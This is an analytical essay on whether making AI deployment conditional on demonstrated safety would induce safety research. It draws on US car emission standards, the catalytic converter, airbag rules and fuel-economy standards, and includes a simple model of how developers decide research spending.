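# Making AI deployment conditional on demonstrated safety as a way to induce safety research

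## How a condition on deployment could pay for safety research

A deployment gate is a rule or policy that lets a company sell or use a product only after the product has met a stated safety requirement. Gates are common outside computing. Before selling a new model in the United States, a carmaker must send exhaust test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and obtain a certificate (National Research Council, *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006). Makers of new drugs, pesticides and food additives have to provide similar proof. The idea is more recent in artificial intelligence (AI). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) discusses a government licence for the wide release of frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A developer would obtain the licence by showing that it complied with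 a set of safety standards.

The usual argument for a gate is that it keeps unsafe products off the market. Supporters of gates for AI also claim that a gate gets developers to pay for safety research, because they need the research to enter the market. But a firm that faces a gate can instead drop the product or press for relief, which means a delay, waiver or weakening of a requirement for firms that have not met it.

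### Requirements that call for research

Some conditions on deployment can be met without any research. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, distinguish innovation, the first commercially successful use of a new technical idea, from diffusion, the spread of existing technology. A requirement that existing equipment can meet produces diffusion, because firms can buy and install that equipment. A technology-forcing standard is a legal requirement that existing technology cannot meet, with a deadline for meeting it.

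Smog control rules have differed in whether they waited for the technology needed to meet them. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission-control devices on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers told him that any such rule would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market. Congress took the opposite approach in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which ordered a 90% cut in three exhaust pollutants from new cars by 1975, although it was unclear at the time how carmakers would achieve it. The National Research Council contrasts this with practice in Europe, where governments required new controls on vehicles only after those controls had succeeded in the American market. The Council counts a rule as technology forcing only if an experiment or pilot has already shown that the technology can work, though the technology need not be ready for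 wide commercial use.

Congress set carmakers a performance standard, which specifies the result to be achieved and leaves the method to the firm. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, notes that such a standard needs both a criterion and a test protocol, so that a firm can choose its own design and then show that it passes. In their 2001 survey of the economics of environmental technology, Jaffe, Newell and Stavins conclude that rules that prescribe the equipment instead tend to freeze development. They cite a model by Magat in which every policy he compared, except prescribed technology, steered innovation towards lower emissions.

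In AI, safety knowledge and capability knowledge overlap, so work on one also advances the other. This overlap, called entanglement, is mostly absent from work on exhaust emissions. One example is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, lists it among the methods that make a model less toxic and more likely to refuse help with misconduct. The same kind of training taught language models to follow instructions instead of merely continuing a text, which did a lot to make them useful. It was both safety research and product development, so an official with a budget for safety research would have had trouble deciding whether to fund it.

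### The argument in steps

The case for gates as a source of research runs as follows.

1. The developer wants the revenue that a new model would bring.

2. The gate withholds that revenue until the model meets the safety requirement.

3. Safety research raises the chance that the model will meet it.

4. So the developer buys safety research, and goes on buying it for as long as another dollar of research adds more than a dollar of expected revenue. The value of release is the most it would ever spend.

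Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a version of this argument for its own scaling policy in 2023. Part of the appeal is that someone only has to judge the finished product, whereas a subsidy would require an official to decide which projects count as safety research. A developer can still meet the condition through work that also makes the model more capable.

Economists would recognise this mechanism as induced innovation, which is research and invention that happens because a price, rule or policy has made it more profitable. John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Jaffe and colleagues extend the idea to regulation, since a limit on pollution makes polluting costly even where nobody charges a price for it. They report fairly good evidence for the effect of prices. Newell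 and co-authors, for example, estimated that the energy efficiency of air conditioners and gas water heaters on sale in 1993 would have been about a quarter to a half lower if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level. They found that efficiency standards had also produced significant innovation. Jaffe and colleagues found very little analysis, theoretical or empirical, of technology-forcing rules as such. The general principle therefore gives some support to gates, but how well they work can only be judged from their record.

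Without a condition on deployment, a developer might not do the research, partly because others get much of the benefit. Research results leak to competitors and customers, which Jaffe and colleagues treat as a standing reason why private firms do too little research of any kind. Tsoy finds a related gap in a formal model of an AI supply chain, where one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider may invest too little in safety because the fees it can negotiate do not fully repay it for the gains its investment creates. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. A condition on deployment does not stop the leakage, but it rewards the developer for the research with permission to sell its own model, a benefit the developer keeps for itself.

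The developer does not have to do the safety research itself. Ashford and colleagues point out that the response to a regulation can come from the regulated firm, a pollution-control specialist, or a newcomer with a substitute product. The response can also start early. The manufacturer of PCBs, a class of toxic industrial chemicals, and other companies began looking for substitutes after the government voiced concern, years before any formal rule.

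### A small model of the spending decision

The model below uses a little algebra to make the fourth step more exact. It only illustrates the step and isn't evidence for it, because its central formula is an assumption.

Suppose that deployment is worth V to the developer, and that spending x on safety research meets the requirement with probability x/(x + K). K measures difficulty: it is the sum that buys an even chance of passing. The developer's expected profit is

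V · x/(x + K) − x.

It should stop spending when the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected revenue, that is, when VK/(x + K)² = 1. Solving for x gives the best level of spending:

x = √(KV) − K, or zero if K is at least V.

Now add a chance r that an unmet requirement ends in a waiver. The developer then has a chance r of collecting V even if the research fails. All that success can add is the remainder, so (1 − r)V takes the place of V in the formula. With V at $1,000m the results are these:

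| Difficulty K | Best spending, no waivers | Chance of passing, no waivers | Best spending if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $90m | 90% | about $61m |
| $250m | $250m | 50% | about $104m |
| $640m | $160m | 20% | nothing |
| $1,000m | nothing | 0% | nothing |

In this model, the developer's spending first rises with the difficulty of the requirement, K, and then falls. An easy requirement costs little to meet, while spending on a very hard one is unlikely to pay off. At K = $1,000m, the developer abandons the product. Spending peaks when K is a quarter of the value of release, V. The developer then spends a quarter of V, far below V, the most it could justify spending.

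A 50% chance of a waiver cuts research spending by about a third for the easy requirement, by more than half for the middle one, and to zero for the hard one, so it does the most damage where the most research is needed. At K = $250m, that chance also raises the developer's expected profit from $250m to about $543m. The developer would therefore rationally spend up to $293m on lobbying or litigation to create it, which is more than it would spend on research if it expected no waiver.

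The model leaves out a good deal. A real developer that fails can try again, though it loses months of sales. It would also do some safety work without any gate, to keep customers and avoid lawsuits, so the gate induces only the extra work. Still, judging by the algebra, the things to look for in real cases are how difficult and how credible the requirement is, what exactly the test covers, and whether rivals face the same gate.

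### Difficulty

Ashford and colleagues call stringency the most important influence on innovation, and note that most American environmental, health and safety rules of the early 1970s could be met with existing technology. In the model, stricter rules induce more research only up to a point, beyond which they induce less. Nobody knows in advance where that point is. Jaffe and colleagues write that regulators can usually assume some improvement is feasible but cannot know how much, so they either set an unambitious standard or risk an unachievable one. Firms know more, but they have a strong incentive to claim that the technology is ruinously expensive.

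Both industry and regulators have misjudged how hard a rule would be to meet. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a literature review from a Washington think tank, describes two American cases. Electric utilities predicted bankruptcy when regulators required scrubbers, which remove pollutants from power-plant smoke, but the scrubbers turned out to be relatively cheap. California required zero-emission vehicles in 1990 and had to scale the rule back when carmakers could not produce them at reasonable cost.

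AI probably contains both kinds of problem. Filters that block requests for help with weapons already exist, and a developer can improve them by spending more. Nobody has yet shown, even at pilot scale, how to prove that a highly capable model has no harmful aims of its own. A gate that required such a proof would go beyond technology forcing as the National Research Council defines it, and the developer might reasonably estimate that K exceeds V.

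### Credibility

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller 2006) models the problem as a game in four periods. The regulator announces a standard, firms decide how much to invest in meeting it, the regulator may revise the standard after seeing the results, and the firms then compete in the market. In the third period, a regulator who cares about the public will want to loosen a standard that no firm can meet cheaply, because enforcing it would cost society a lot. Firms anticipate this and can get a looser standard by inventing less. This can happen even if the regulator is neither corrupt nor weak, as long as it cannot bind itself or its successors in advance.

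The same difficulty is worse when companies set their own conditions for deployment, because the company that wants the revenue also decides whether to waive them.

A good gate can allow some exceptions. Ashford and colleagues think that excessive uncertainty about a rule can paralyse an industry, but that too much certainty produces only minimum compliance. They describe innovation waivers in American environmental law, which excuse a firm from an existing requirement while it develops a new technology, and they favour some leniency towards a firm that has tried in good faith and fallen short. In the model, a waiver does damage when the developer can expect it whatever it does. If r rises with the developer's own research, the prospect of relief can be a reason to spend. In practice, this depends on whether officials can tell an honest failure from a staged one, so ITIF advises them to acquire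 enough technical understanding to judge an industry's progress for themselves.

### What exactly the test covers

Making deployment conditional on safety spares officials from classifying research projects, but somebody has to measure safety instead. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash (2003) report that regulators and academics at a workshop saw this as the main limit on performance standards, because regulators must be able to specify, measure and monitor performance, and the information may be hard or impossible to get. Standards can be tight, such as requiring vegetation to be at least three feet from a railway track, or loose, such as requiring that it not become a fire hazard. Some rely on measurement, such as a continuous monitor in a smokestack, and others on prediction, such as a computer simulation of a nuclear plant. A safety test on an AI model before release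 is closer to the simulation. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of evaluations on which to base standards. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese adds that performance rules also differ in how close the required result is to the regulator's real goal and in who has to prove compliance.

Any gap between the test and actual safety matters because the developer pays for whatever passes the test. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting about 480,000 diesel cars with devices that defeated emissions tests. The cars had met the requirement in the laboratory, but the company had spent its money on passing the test instead of reducing pollution.

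Even an accurate test has a further weakness if it is only pass/fail. The developer receives V for passing and nothing more for passing by a wide margin, so the condition gives it no reason to exceed the requirement. Under a pollution tax, by contrast, every further reduction saves the firm money. Under a pass/fail test, a firm may even have reason to hide what it could do. In Puller's model, a regulator who sees that compliance has become cheap has a reason to tighten the standard, and the innovator then loses part of its gain.

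### Whether rivals face the same gate

If a competitor can sell without passing, a developer that stops to do research loses customers, which reduces V and the research budget. If every developer must meet the same condition, competition can have the opposite effect. Puller shows that a firm that finds a cheap way to comply may want a stricter standard, since it will hurt competitors more. Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules. This motive works against the temptation to hold back inventions, but it is absent when there is only one firm.

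Developers can also earn revenue without passing the gate. ITIF lists limited scope for moving production to "pollution havens" among twelve conditions that favour innovation, though none guarantees it. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues observed that developers may use a model internally, or sell what it produces, without releasing it widely. A gate on release alone would not affect that income. They also worried that excessive regulation would burden research on reliability and safety, which a gate is meant to encourage.

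The effect of a safety condition also depends on which firms in the supply chain must meet it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose model and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. If the regulator sets a weak minimum for the specialists alone, the developer can cut its own safety work, knowing that the specialists must make up the difference. In their numerical example, safety falls in two of three fields of use. Setting suitable minimums for both avoids this and can leave both better off. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect, and attributes the earlier result to that model's simpler cost function and lack of direct competition between specialists. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment whether it applies to the provider or to the firms downstream, but a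 strict one cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Both results are theoretical, so the backfiring effect remains a possibility to check for, especially where a law puts the whole duty on the companies that use a model rather than the company that trained it.

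## Car emission standards and the catalytic converter, with airbags as a contrast

The American limits on car exhaust applied to every company selling cars in the country, domestic or foreign, so no rival could undercut a complying firm by skipping the research. It was unclear how hard the limits would be to meet and whether the government would stick to them.

Congress set the limits in December 1970, in amendments to the Clean Air Act. New cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 cars by model year 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars by model year 1976. The limits were 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide, 0.41 for hydrocarbons and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. No car in production could meet them. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, told the press that the amendments could do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

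Carmakers had done fairly little about exhaust until then. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) recounts that in 1961 the industry voluntarily fitted cars sold in California with a ventilation device that reduced the gases leaking from the engine's crankcase, but did not go on to develop other devices. When California issued emission standards in 1966, carmakers met them by modifying their engines.

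Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that government had to shape the market because individual buyers would not pay more for a cleaner car. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* describes him as speaking in favour of the new law. If Myers was right, carmakers had little to gain from exhaust research without a rule, which makes the rule's effect easier to see.

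### How the catalysts work

If petrol burned completely, it would leave only carbon dioxide and water. In a real engine, some fuel comes out unburned (the hydrocarbons) or partly burned (the carbon monoxide). Nitrogen oxides form when the heat in the cylinder makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. Some engine adjustments that reduce the first two pollutants increase the third, which limits how much a carmaker can reduce all three by tuning alone.

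An oxidation catalyst removes carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons after they leave the engine. The exhaust passes over platinum and palladium, spread thinly on a ceramic honeycomb or on a bed of pellets. On the metal surface the pollutants react with oxygen at a much lower temperature than they otherwise would:

2 CO + O₂ → 2 CO₂

Hydrocarbons turn into carbon dioxide and water in the same way. The reactions need spare oxygen, so many cars carried a pump that blew air into the exhaust. The reactions do not use up the catalyst's metals, but lead coats their surface and stops them working. In 1970 nearly all petrol contained lead, which refiners added to prevent engine knock. Even a carmaker with a perfect catalyst would have depended on other companies to supply unleaded petrol, and the EPA had to order larger petrol stations to stock it from mid-1974.

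Nitrogen oxides require the opposite reaction, because the catalyst has to take oxygen away. A three-way catalyst handles all three pollutants at once. It usually contains rhodium as well, and it uses one pollutant to remove another:

2 NO + 2 CO → N₂ + 2 CO₂

This works only if the engine receives almost exactly the right mixture, about 14.7 parts of air to one part of petrol by weight. With too much air, the oxygen uses up the carbon monoxide before it can react with the nitrogen oxides. With too little, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons escape. The carburettors of the time could not hold the mixture that steady. The solution was an exhaust sensor that detects leftover oxygen and an electronic controller that keeps correcting the fuel supply.

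The three-way catalyst therefore brought electronics into the engine, and a reluctant effort to clean the exhaust ended up improving the car in other ways. Johnson's longer study for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) describes how engineers in the 1980s and 1990s used computers to optimise combustion.

Inventors had built exhaust catalysts in the 1950s, but leaded petrol ruined them. The limits on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons were technology forcing in the National Research Council's sense, because the principle worked but in 1970 nobody could yet mass-produce a device that lasted. The nitrogen oxide limit was much further from anything carmakers could build.

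### The fight over relief

The 1970 amendments allowed the EPA's administrator to suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. The companies applied for a suspension in 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, the first administrator, refused in May.

To judge the applications, the EPA had to find out what the technology could do. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how little anyone knew. No carmaker could see how far its competitors had got, because the 1969 settlement of an antitrust suit accusing the carmakers of conspiring to hold back emission controls forbade them to share research on the subject. Between 1972 and 1975 the EPA made its own technical assessments and held hearings on whether to suspend the standards. Vinsel argues that the agency thereby established the state of the art for the carmakers, their suppliers and consumer advocates as well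 as for its own staff.

One benefit of the suspension clause was that a firm seeking relief had to make its case to an agency that was also hearing from its competitors. The ban on sharing research may have helped too, by making it harder for carmakers to agree on what was impossible. The agency's priorities also changed during the 1970s, as EPA engineers moved from strict standards based on health to more flexible ones based on available technology (Jongmin Lee, *Engineering the Environment*, 2013).

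International Harvester, a truck maker, and the three big carmakers challenged the EPA's refusal to postpone the 1975 limits, and in February 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the agency. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, the court noted that no test car had yet driven 50,000 miles while staying within the limits. The EPA had predicted that cars would do so by adjusting the companies' test data for various factors. The court agreed that carmakers had to show that the technology was unavailable, but found that they had raised enough doubt that the EPA now had to show its prediction was reliable.

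The court also compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly refusing to suspend the standards could stop production at a major carmaker, with heavy losses for workers and the economy, while wrongly suspending them would mean one more year of somewhat dirtier new cars. By that reasoning, a regulator who is unsure should usually grant the delay, and a firm's lawyers would almost certainly notice this.

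The judges made a related point about Ford, which seemed to be ahead of its competitors. If one of the big three failed to meet the standard in 1974, the government would probably loosen it to a level that company could meet. Ford would then have spent money to meet a limit that nobody enforced. Puller's model has a similar logic, but the judges reasoned from the facts of an actual case.

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Within days a Senate subcommittee held three days of hearings on it, published as the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). More relief followed. Franckx (2014), in *Regulatory emission limits for mobile sources and the Porter hypothesis*, sets out the sequence, drawing on a 2005 history by the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave:

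- In June 1973 the EPA delayed the nitrogen oxide limit as well.
- Congress then kept interim standards in place until 1977 for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons and until 1978 for nitrogen oxides. Its 1974 legislation allowed the EPA to add one more year.
- In 1975 the EPA used that extra year for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, because of concern about sulphates.
- By 1977 the agency had no power to delay further, and Congress changed the law itself. It moved hydrocarbons to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

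The reason for the 1975 extension was a side effect of the catalytic converter, rather than a simple failure by carmakers to find a solution. Catalysts can turn the sulphur in petrol into sulphuric acid, and an editorial in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that an EPA scientist feared the acid could harm people with heart and lung disease. By then the agency was paying for research into pollution from the device that its own rule had brought about.

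| Pollutant | Limit set in 1970 (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year in force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 | 6 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 | 18 years |

Catalysts arrived on the original date, even though the table alone makes it look as if the government backed down. The interim standards for 1975 were much looser than the final ones, at 15 grams of carbon monoxide and 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons per mile in most of the country, with tighter limits in California, but they were still strict enough that most carmakers installed oxidation catalysts that year. Franckx reports that by 1977 only about 10% of models complied without a converter.

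In the small model in the previous section, a waiver is all or nothing. Under the relief of 1973, however, a carmaker still had to meet the interim limit before it could sell a 1975 car. I think this is the main reason so many postponements did so little damage to the research on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons.

The nitrogen oxide limit was the hardest to meet and got the longest delay, as one would expect from the model. But Lee and co-authors credit even the relaxed limit of 1.0 grams with finally making carmakers give up on engine modifications and commit to catalysts.

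Some people suspected Chrysler of stalling at the time, and according to Franckx, some authors have argued that it invested little in research during these years. Congress still relaxed the law in 1977, so Chrysler received the same relief as firms that had tried harder, whether or not it had held back on purpose.

The early deadlines also hurt buyers, because carmakers detuned their engines before catalysts were ready and the cars drove worse. Franckx cites Bresnahan and Yao's finding that, just after the rules took effect, these performance losses were as large as the manufacturers' costs and the wasted fuel combined. After 1973 the technology improved quickly, and in most periods this offset the tightening of the standards. The EPA later put the cost of a 90% cut in emissions at about $746 per car.

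### Who did the research

Much of the early work came from component suppliers, which the law did not regulate. In *Forcing technological change*, Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010) combined patents with expert interviews, engineering conference papers and learning curves, which track how costs fall with experience. They found that suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that carmakers gradually took over as the main source. The suppliers included Engelhard and W.R. Grace, which made catalysts; Corning, which made the ceramic supports; and Universal Oil Products.

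This sequence makes sense given the technology. An oxidation catalyst is a separate component that a chemical company can develop and sell. A three-way system has to work with the fuel supply and the engine controls, which carmakers know best. Franckx describes a related study by Lee and Veloso, which separated patents on components from patents on how the components fit together. When the standards were changing, carmakers' patents shifted towards components and suppliers' patents shifted towards fitting them together. Each side was learning the other's work, perhaps because they could not otherwise agree on a design.

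Carmakers chose different solutions. General Motors developed a converter filled with pellets, while Ford used a single honeycomb block. Honda met the 1975 interim standards with its CVCC engine, and Chrysler introduced an engine that burned a fuel mixture with extra air. A rule requiring catalytic converters would not have allowed the Honda and Chrysler engines as alternatives.

The main statistical evidence comes from a 2007 paper by Lee and colleagues, an early version of Lee, Veloso and Hounshell's *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (2011). They searched American patents by keyword and patent class, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant ones, such as those for power plant catalysts. This left 2,098 patents on car emission control that firms had applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle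 of the decade, and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, when they rose again.

The researchers then tested whether patenting rose and fell with the strictness of the rules. They measured strictness by the estimated cost of emission-control devices, either one year earlier or averaged over the previous three years. They split the data into seven periods and used a statistical model for counts to estimate the effect of cost in each. They also controlled for the total number of car patents, in case carmakers were patenting more overall.

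Cost had a clear positive effect in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the years around the two laws that went furthest beyond existing technology.

| Patents filed by | Number in sample | Coefficient, 1970–73 | Coefficient, 1990–93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 2,098 | 0.061 | 0.003 |
| Carmakers | 954 | 0.078 | 0.004 |
| Suppliers | 1,153 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

A coefficient of 0.061 means that one more unit of device cost was associated with about 6% more patents. Carmakers and suppliers both responded to the rules. Suppliers filed about 55% of the patents over the whole period, although the counts for the two groups add up to slightly more than the total.

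For 1978–81 the coefficient for all firms was slightly negative, at −0.009, but it was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between firms. They suggest that the 1977 delay had weakened the incentive to invent, which would fit the argument about relief. They also suggest that the industry may already have developed three-way catalysts by the mid-1970s and so had less left to invent.

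The 2011 article describes American firms' advantage as temporary. Among the six American firms tested (General Motors, Ford and the four suppliers named above), patents rose with device cost in 1970–73, with a coefficient of 0.040. Controlling for patenting by foreign firms reduced the coefficient to 0.025, which was only weakly significant. For 1990–93, the effect disappeared with the same control. Over the full period, foreign firms filed about 40 of these patents a year and American firms about 28. Franckx cites a separate count in which foreign inventors, mainly German and Japanese, already held 66% of American patents on vehicle pollution by 1977.

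For the argument about deployment conditions, the nationality of the inventors doesn't matter much, because the limits covered foreign firms too.

### Did the rule cause the research?

The patent study has several weaknesses as a test of cause and effect. The most basic is that it has no comparison group, because every firm in the sample sold cars or parts in a market where the rule applied. Other events in the same years could also have affected patenting, including the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 and the fuel-economy standards that Congress passed in 1975.

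Device cost is also an awkward measure of strictness. It depends partly on what engineers have invented, so a breakthrough that made devices cheaper would look like a looser rule. Lee and colleagues also assumed that device cost stayed the same from 1970 to 1972, so with a one-year lag, their estimate for 1970–73 must rest on very little change in cost. The gap between 0.061 and 0.003 is hard to interpret too, because devices were still cheap in the first period and one more unit of cost was a bigger step. I would not use these coefficients to argue that the 1970 law had twenty times the effect of the 1990 law.

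A second paper by the same team shows how much the choice of model matters. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, used nearly the same set of emission patents (2,108 from 1968 to 1998) but estimated one average effect of cost for the whole period. That effect was not significant (−0.085, with a standard error of 0.088). The researchers point out that almost no new rules arrived in the 1980s, so an average over three decades hides what happened in the 1970s and 1990s. They may well be right, but their evidence for the rule's effect is the estimates for individual years, which were high through most of the 1970s and again in the early 1990s. Each estimate picks up everything unusual about its year, and the Clean Air Act was only part of that.

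Patent counts also give a minor improvement the same weight as the three-way catalyst. The researchers acknowledge that the counts cannot show whether carmakers cut other research to do this work.

Franckx's survey, funded by an association of catalyst manufacturers, also describes better evidence about what caused the research. Hascic and co-authors studied patents from developed countries between 1978 and 2005, separating changes to the engine from devices that clean the exhaust after combustion. Engine changes can save fuel as well as reduce pollution, and patents on them responded to both petrol prices and regulation. Exhaust devices don't benefit the driver, and patents on them responded mainly to regulation, with little influence from petrol prices or the general rate of invention. If the oil shocks were the real cause of the research, patents on exhaust devices should have responded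 to petrol prices too.

European governments waited until 1993 to require emission levels equivalent to the American ones of 1987. Franckx reports evidence that German carmakers were already building cars to the stricter American limits for export, and that Germany supported tighter European rules partly for this reason. The same companies, with the same engineers, built cars to different standards because the limits differed between markets.

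The German example shows that rules decide which cars get a catalytic converter, but not that the converter would never have existed without them. Franckx concedes that regulation may mainly have sped up inventions that were coming anyway, at least for improvements that also benefited drivers, such as electronic engine control. I find this plausible for the electronics but much less so for the converter, which had failed to reach the market for well over a decade before 1970.

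Another study in the survey measures research spending instead of patents. Managi and co-authors followed 75 firms in the Japanese car industry from 1990 to 2002 and found that stricter exhaust rules raised spending on research and development, more among carmakers than among makers of parts and bodies. Although this result concerns another country and a later period, it is the closest thing here to direct evidence that a condition on sale makes regulated firms pay for research.

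### The same industry and a different rule

While carmakers were working on catalysts, another new agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was trying to force a second technology on them. In 1970 it required "passive" crash protection, meaning protection that works without the driver or passengers doing anything. Roughly four in five cars had seat belts by then, but only 25–30% of motorists wore them. The rule was to cover front seats from July 1973 and all seats from July 1974.

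Like the exhaust limits, this was a performance standard. A carmaker had to crash a car into a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour, at angles of up to 30 degrees, and keep the forces on a 5-foot-9-inch dummy inside within set limits. John Volpe, the Secretary of Transportation, made clear publicly that he had airbags in mind.

The carmakers took the agency to court. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, a federal appeals court ruled in December 1972 that NHTSA could force carmakers to develop new technology. But it also found that the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough for the test to be objective, and it blocked the performance standard for airbags until NHTSA fixed this.

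NHTSA had also accepted an alternative in October 1971, the interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Ford postponed airbags and chose the interlock. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned any interlock requirement.

General Motors put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets for field tests in 1973, ordered 100,000 airbag sensors from the Eaton Corporation, and offered airbags as an option on some 1974 models. It sold only about 10,000 of them by 1976, although buyers who chose an airbag avoided the unpopular interlock. The company then stopped offering them and joined the rest of the industry in opposing the rule.

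After that, policy changed mostly because administrations changed. In 1977 the Department of Transportation issued a new passive-restraint requirement, starting with 1982 models. NHTSA cancelled it in 1981, under President Reagan.

The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. NHTSA had argued that the rule would do little good because carmakers planned to comply by installing automatic seat belts that people could detach. The Court held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags before dropping the rule, and that it had dismissed the automatic belts too quickly. The Court counted about 60 rulemaking notices on the requirement up to that point.

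In 1984 the government reinstated the rule and phased it in, covering 10% of 1987 models, 25% of 1988 models, 40% of 1989 models and all cars from 1990. Carmakers could still choose between airbags and automatic belts, and Chrysler made driver airbags standard in its American-built cars in 1988. In 1991 Congress specifically required airbags in cars built from September 1997, 24 years after the original deadline for front seats. The requirement applied to light trucks a year later.

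### Why catalysts succeeded sooner

Gerard and Lave (2002) attribute the difference to how the two agencies enforced their rules. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the paper, the EPA needed an act of Congress to postpone its deadlines, while NHTSA could postpone its own. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from fighting NHTSA.

This explanation is too simple as stated, because the EPA granted delays in April 1973, June 1973 and 1975 without waiting for Congress to set a new deadline. But the law limited each delay and required the agency to judge whether the technology was available. When the agency ran out of permitted delays in 1977, the companies had to go to Congress. NHTSA, by contrast, could amend, replace or cancel its requirement whenever its leadership changed. I think a weaker version of the explanation holds: it helped that the EPA's power to grant relief was narrow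 and eventually ran out.

The EPA certified new models before sale, whereas under American vehicle safety law carmakers certify their own compliance and the regulator checks afterwards. The passive-restraint rule was therefore a weaker condition on sale by design, and for most of the 1970s and 1980s it required nothing new.

Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), put much of the blame on the courts, whose close review of new rules pushed NHTSA towards recalls and away from forcing technology. The Chrysler ruling supports their view. But the EPA lost an important case within a few months of that ruling, and its programme survived. The Supreme Court also saved the passive-restraint rule in 1983. Courts slowed both programmes, so they probably cannot explain most of the difference.

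John Graham argued in 1989 that carmakers offered airbags in the late 1980s because they sensed that customers had become willing to pay for safety. The poor sales of the General Motors airbags suggest that customers were not willing in 1974. Their reluctance also helps to explain why a carmaker would fight the airbag rule harder than the emission standards. A firm that sold airbags while its competitors sold belts took a commercial risk, but every carmaker had to clean its exhaust in the same year, so none had to persuade buyers that a catalyst was worth the money.

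Lee and colleagues disagree with Graham, or at least think he leaves out the rule's effect on research. They found 6,357 American patents on car safety from 1968 to 1998. Patenting rose with the cost of required safety equipment. When they looked at individual technologies, this relationship held for airbags but not for seat belts. They conclude that the regulation stimulated airbag development, even though airbags took so long to reach buyers.

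Their result does not rule out Graham's explanation. The cost of safety equipment rises when carmakers install more airbags, whatever their reason. The reinstated rule and the new demand came at almost the same time in the late 1980s, so a count of patents cannot separate their effects.

I think the estimates for single years are more informative, although the paper emphasizes them less. With controls for cost and for car patents overall, safety patents were clearly above the baseline from 1971 to 1973, when carmakers still expected to need airbags soon. They were no different from the baseline in 1974 and 1975, and well below it by 1976. Emission patents stayed above their own baseline until 1979. The safety figures also cover tyres, bumpers and many other features, so they only roughly reflect airbag research. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if carmakers did research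 for as long as they believed in the deadline.

Some of the difference was probably technical. Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat both technologies as finished once a few cars carried them. General Motors had a working airbag on sale in 1974, but its effect on people sitting out of position was already controversial. The 1970 test could not settle this, because it used one dummy the size of an average man. When airbags became common in the 1990s, they killed some children and small adults. In 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to require protection for occupants of all sizes and to minimise the risk to infants and children, with full compliance due by 2006 at the latest.

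## Fuel-economy standards and the choice between efficiency and power

A catalytic converter does nothing for the driver, so carmakers had little reason to develop one until the law required it. But buyers already want some of what a more efficient engine can give them. An engineer who gets more work out of a gallon of petrol can use the gain to make a car that burns less, or a faster or heavier car that burns the same amount. The research is the same either way, and the carmaker decides afterwards how to use it. Fuel economy is therefore the closest historical match to entanglement, even though saving fuel is not a safety goal.

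A fuel-economy requirement may lead carmakers to improve their engines faster and to use more of each improvement to save fuel. Economists call the first effect a change in the rate of technical progress and the second a change in its direction, and they have estimated the two separately.

### How the standards work

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, after the oil shock, to reduce the country's dependence on Middle Eastern oil. NHTSA, the agency behind the airbag rule, runs the programme. The standard for cars began at 18 miles per gallon for 1978 models and reached 27.5 for 1985 models. After General Motors and Ford petitioned for relief, NHTSA lowered it for a few years. It returned to 27.5 in 1990 and stayed there for two decades.

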